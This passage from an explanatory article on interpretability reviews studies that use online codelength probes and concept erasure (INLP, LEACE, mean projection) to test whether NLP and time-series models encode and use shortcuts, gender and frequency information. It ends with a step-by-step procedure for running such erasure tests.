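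Mendelson and Belinkov then used online codes with a linear probe to measure how easily the probe could learn whether a sentence pair had the shortcut property. They balanced the two classes, so the uniform and class-frequency codes have the same length. One of their tests on MNLI used pairs in which the second sentence is a subsequence of the first but does not follow from it. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT classified 6.5% of these correctly, and compression of the subsequence property was 3.2. The most successful debiased model classified 57.6% correctly, and compression rose to 4.7. The codelength of the 5,432 training labels therefore fell from about 1,700 bits to about 1,160.

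The table shows the correlation, across debiased models, between improvement on such difficult test sets and compression of the shortcut.

| Shortcut | SNLI | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| All words shared | 0.75 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Subsequence | 0.67 | 0.63 | not tested |

Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, and none of the seven is significant at the 5% level by the usual two-sided test. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is stronger evidence. On MNLI and FEVER, every debiased model had higher compression than the ordinary one, although the largest increase on FEVER was from 2.97 to 3.31. Compression was higher even for negation words on MNLI, where some debiased models did no better on the difficult test set. Raising γ from 1 to 4 within a single method also raised compression.

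There were exceptions on SNLI. For shared words, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression than ordinary BERT (4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6) but did better on the difficult examples.

Debiasing made the biases easier to extract, but on average it changed compression little for nine general properties of sentences, such as tense. The biases may have become easier to extract because a network has to detect a shortcut to discount it, but the experiments don't test this. They do show that a short code for a bias can accompany less biased behaviour.

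### Gender in representations and in predictions

Orgad and colleagues got results closer to the intuitive expectation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations, using either the original biographies or one of three altered datasets. Oversampling repeats biographies, and subsampling drops some, until each occupation has as many women as men. Scrubbing deletes names and words such as "she" and "husband". They then froze RoBERTa and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data, to see whether the bias would return.

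For each occupation, they compute the gap between how often the model correctly classifies women and how often it correctly classifies men. The bias measure in the table is the correlation between this gap and the percentage of women in the occupation.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
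| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to reduce bias far more than the other remedies, but most of the bias came back with the new classification layer. The relatively high compression could have warned of this, because it showed that gender was still easy to extract. Compression explained only 5% of the variance in this bias measure before retraining and 30% afterwards.

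Compression still doesn't predict the bias precisely. Scrubbing halved compression relative to subsampling, but the two models were equally biased after retraining. Across nine bias measures, compression explained 5% to 57% of the variance after retraining.

Orgad and colleagues found stronger relations for coreference between pronouns and occupation words. Compression explained 82% of the variance in the gap between sentences that fit occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them, and 71% after retraining. But the models fall into two groups, which can make the explained variance high even if compression predicts nothing within either group. Models trained on extra sentences with the genders swapped had compression of about 1.5 and a gap of about 2.4 points, while the others had compression of about 2.0 and a gap of about 7 points. For three of the ten measures, compression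 explained less than 6% of the variance after retraining.

Orgad and colleagues note that their result contrasts with Mendelson and Belinkov's, and suggest that social biases may behave differently from dataset shortcuts. The difference in methods could also explain the contrast. Scrubbing removes gender words from the text, so tracking gender helps the model less during training. Focal loss leaves the shortcut in the text and changes only how much each example counts. No study has yet tried both kinds of method on the same bias, so either explanation could be right.

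### Removing gender from a retrieval model

A model can also use a property without it causing the bias that researchers suspect. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of a retrieval model, which turns queries and documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors best match the query's. Gender was easier to extract from these models than from the versions of BERT they started from, with compression 9% to 47% higher.

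Models with higher compression of gender did not retrieve better documents on two large sets of search queries. They retrieved better documents on a smaller set of queries that specify a gender, such as one about the first female prime minister of Finland. There was no such relation for queries that are about people but don't specify a gender.

The researchers then removed gender information with INLP. The quality of results fell by 5 points for gendered queries and stayed the same for neutral ones. The models had therefore been using gender information where it was relevant, and removing it had not damaged them generally. But the gap in quality between queries about men and queries about women remained. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that this gap comes from the queries or the documents, for example poorer articles about women.

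Their conclusion is plausible, but they did not remove all the gender information. Compression fell to 1.4, which they describe as nearly no information, but the probe still saved 29% of the bits in the uniform code. The class-frequency code alone gives a compression of only 1.01, because the labels were 55% male and 45% female. Still, if gender information caused the gap, removing most of it should have narrowed the gap, and it did not.

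### When has the information gone?

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) uses codelength to check a method that removes attributes such as race and gender during training. An extra network, the scrubber, alters BERT's representations so that a discriminator can't predict the attribute. The researchers then train a separate probe to recover the attribute and take a longer online code as a sign of better removal.

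The separate probe is necessary because the scrubber can cause the discriminator to fail without removing any information. With one of the paper's loss functions, the scrubber learned to make the discriminator predict the wrong class for a binary attribute. If the discriminator is always wrong, reversing its predictions gives the correct class, so a new probe could still recover the attribute.

| Dataset and attribute | BERT's training | Probe's F1, % | Codelength |
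|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, race | pretrained only | 74.3 | 242.6 |
| Tweets, race | fine-tuned | 81.7 | 176.2 |
| Tweets, race | with the scrubber | 58.2 | 290.6 |
| Biographies, gender | pretrained only | 99.2 | 27.6 |
| Biographies, gender | fine-tuned | 62.3 | 448.9 |
| Biographies, gender | with the scrubber | 57.1 | 449.5 |

For race, the changes in F1 and codelength are consistent in direction. But the tweets have about 166,000 training labels, so the uniform code takes about 166 kilobits. If the published codelengths are in kilobits, all three exceed that, even where the probe's F1 is 82%. In that case, the probe must have been badly overconfident, which is a risk of using standard software with default settings, as this study did.

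Once an attribute is gone from a representation, the best possible code is as long as the class-frequency code. Any length beyond that comes from the probe's mistakes, so a codelength of 290.6 doesn't indicate a cleaner representation than a codelength of 200 would. The scrubbed tweets still give an F1 of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing, so some information about race remains despite the long code. For the biographies, scrubbing lowered F1 by 5 points and left the codelength almost unchanged.

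A well-calibrated probe could also miss information that another kind of probe would find. For example, a linear probe misses a label that depends on whether two digits differ. A claim that information has been removed should therefore be based on tests with several probe families, including nonlinear ones, and it applies only to the families tested.

### Erasing frequency from a time-series model

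*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* combines online codes with erasure in the forecasting model Chronos-Bolt. The researchers gave it pure sine waves of 2 to 250 Hz and trained probes to tell higher frequencies from lower ones in seven ranges. In the four decoder blocks, the probes' online codes were nearly 100% shorter than the uniform code, but they were no shorter when the labels were random.

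Some frequencies were harder to identify because the model cuts the signal into patches of 16 samples. At 32 Hz, each patch contains exactly one cycle, so all the patches are identical and the model can't detect any change from one to the next.

The researchers next used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing linear probes from predicting a property. They erased the distinction between low and high frequencies from one or more layers, let the model continue each wave, and compared the strongest frequency in its output with the original. The root mean squared error was 137.7 Hz without erasure. It rose most, to 140.8 Hz, when they erased the distinction from every layer except the first block. Erasing it from the output layer alone lowered the error to 134.3 Hz.

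These effects are statistically significant but small. The study suggests that frequency information is spread redundantly across layers and partly in nonlinear form. But the effects could also be small because the erasure targeted only a coarse distinction, which leaves much of the information about exact frequency in place. The study reports no comparison with erasing random directions, so the small increase could come from general damage.

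The original error is more revealing. Chronos-Bolt continued the waves accurately only up to about 25 Hz, and its output collapsed above 130 Hz. A model that always produced 126 Hz would have had an error of only about 72 Hz. The probes could read frequency almost perfectly from the decoder, but the model could not reproduce it over most of the range. Erasure added a direct test of the low–high distinction, which showed that the output depended on it very little.

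### How to run the test

The choice of removal method matters as much as the choice of probe. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats part of Elazar and colleagues' experiment on BERT. Removing dependency labels with INLP took 779 projections, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it to 4.7%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of dependency labels in particular.

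Mean projection is gentler, removing one direction per class, which separates the average vector of that class from the average of the rest. With 41 projections, word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random projections. LEACE also lowered accuracy more than random projections did for all three properties in the study. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back to the vectors and retrained the output layer, accuracy reached about 97% with either method, which suggests that the methods had removed little else of importance.

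Random directions are a weak comparison, though. Removing 41 of them reduced performance by only 0.1 points, so removing almost any meaningful property would do more damage. A researcher should also remove an unrelated property that the model encodes equally well.

1. Measure the codelength of the property at the chosen layer, and compare it with the class-frequency code. If no probe beats that code, there is nothing to test.
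2. Erase the property with mean projection or LEACE. Measure the codelength again with linear and nonlinear probes, to see how much remains.
3. Measure the model's behaviour on cases where the property should matter and on cases where it should not, like the gendered and neutral queries.
4. Erase an unrelated property that has the same number of classes and a similar codelength, and measure the behaviour again. Check that both erasures remove equally many directions and move the vectors about equally far.
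5. Repeat the comparison with random directions, and at several layers.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 94%, and it falls to 80% when the property is removed, 83% when an unrelated property is removed, and 93.9% when random directions are removed. Only 3 of the 14 points lost are then specific to the property, since removing the unrelated one lowers accuracy by 11. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have used the property in an earlier layer, or later layers may have made up for the loss, so a null result at one layer doesn't show that the model ignores the property.
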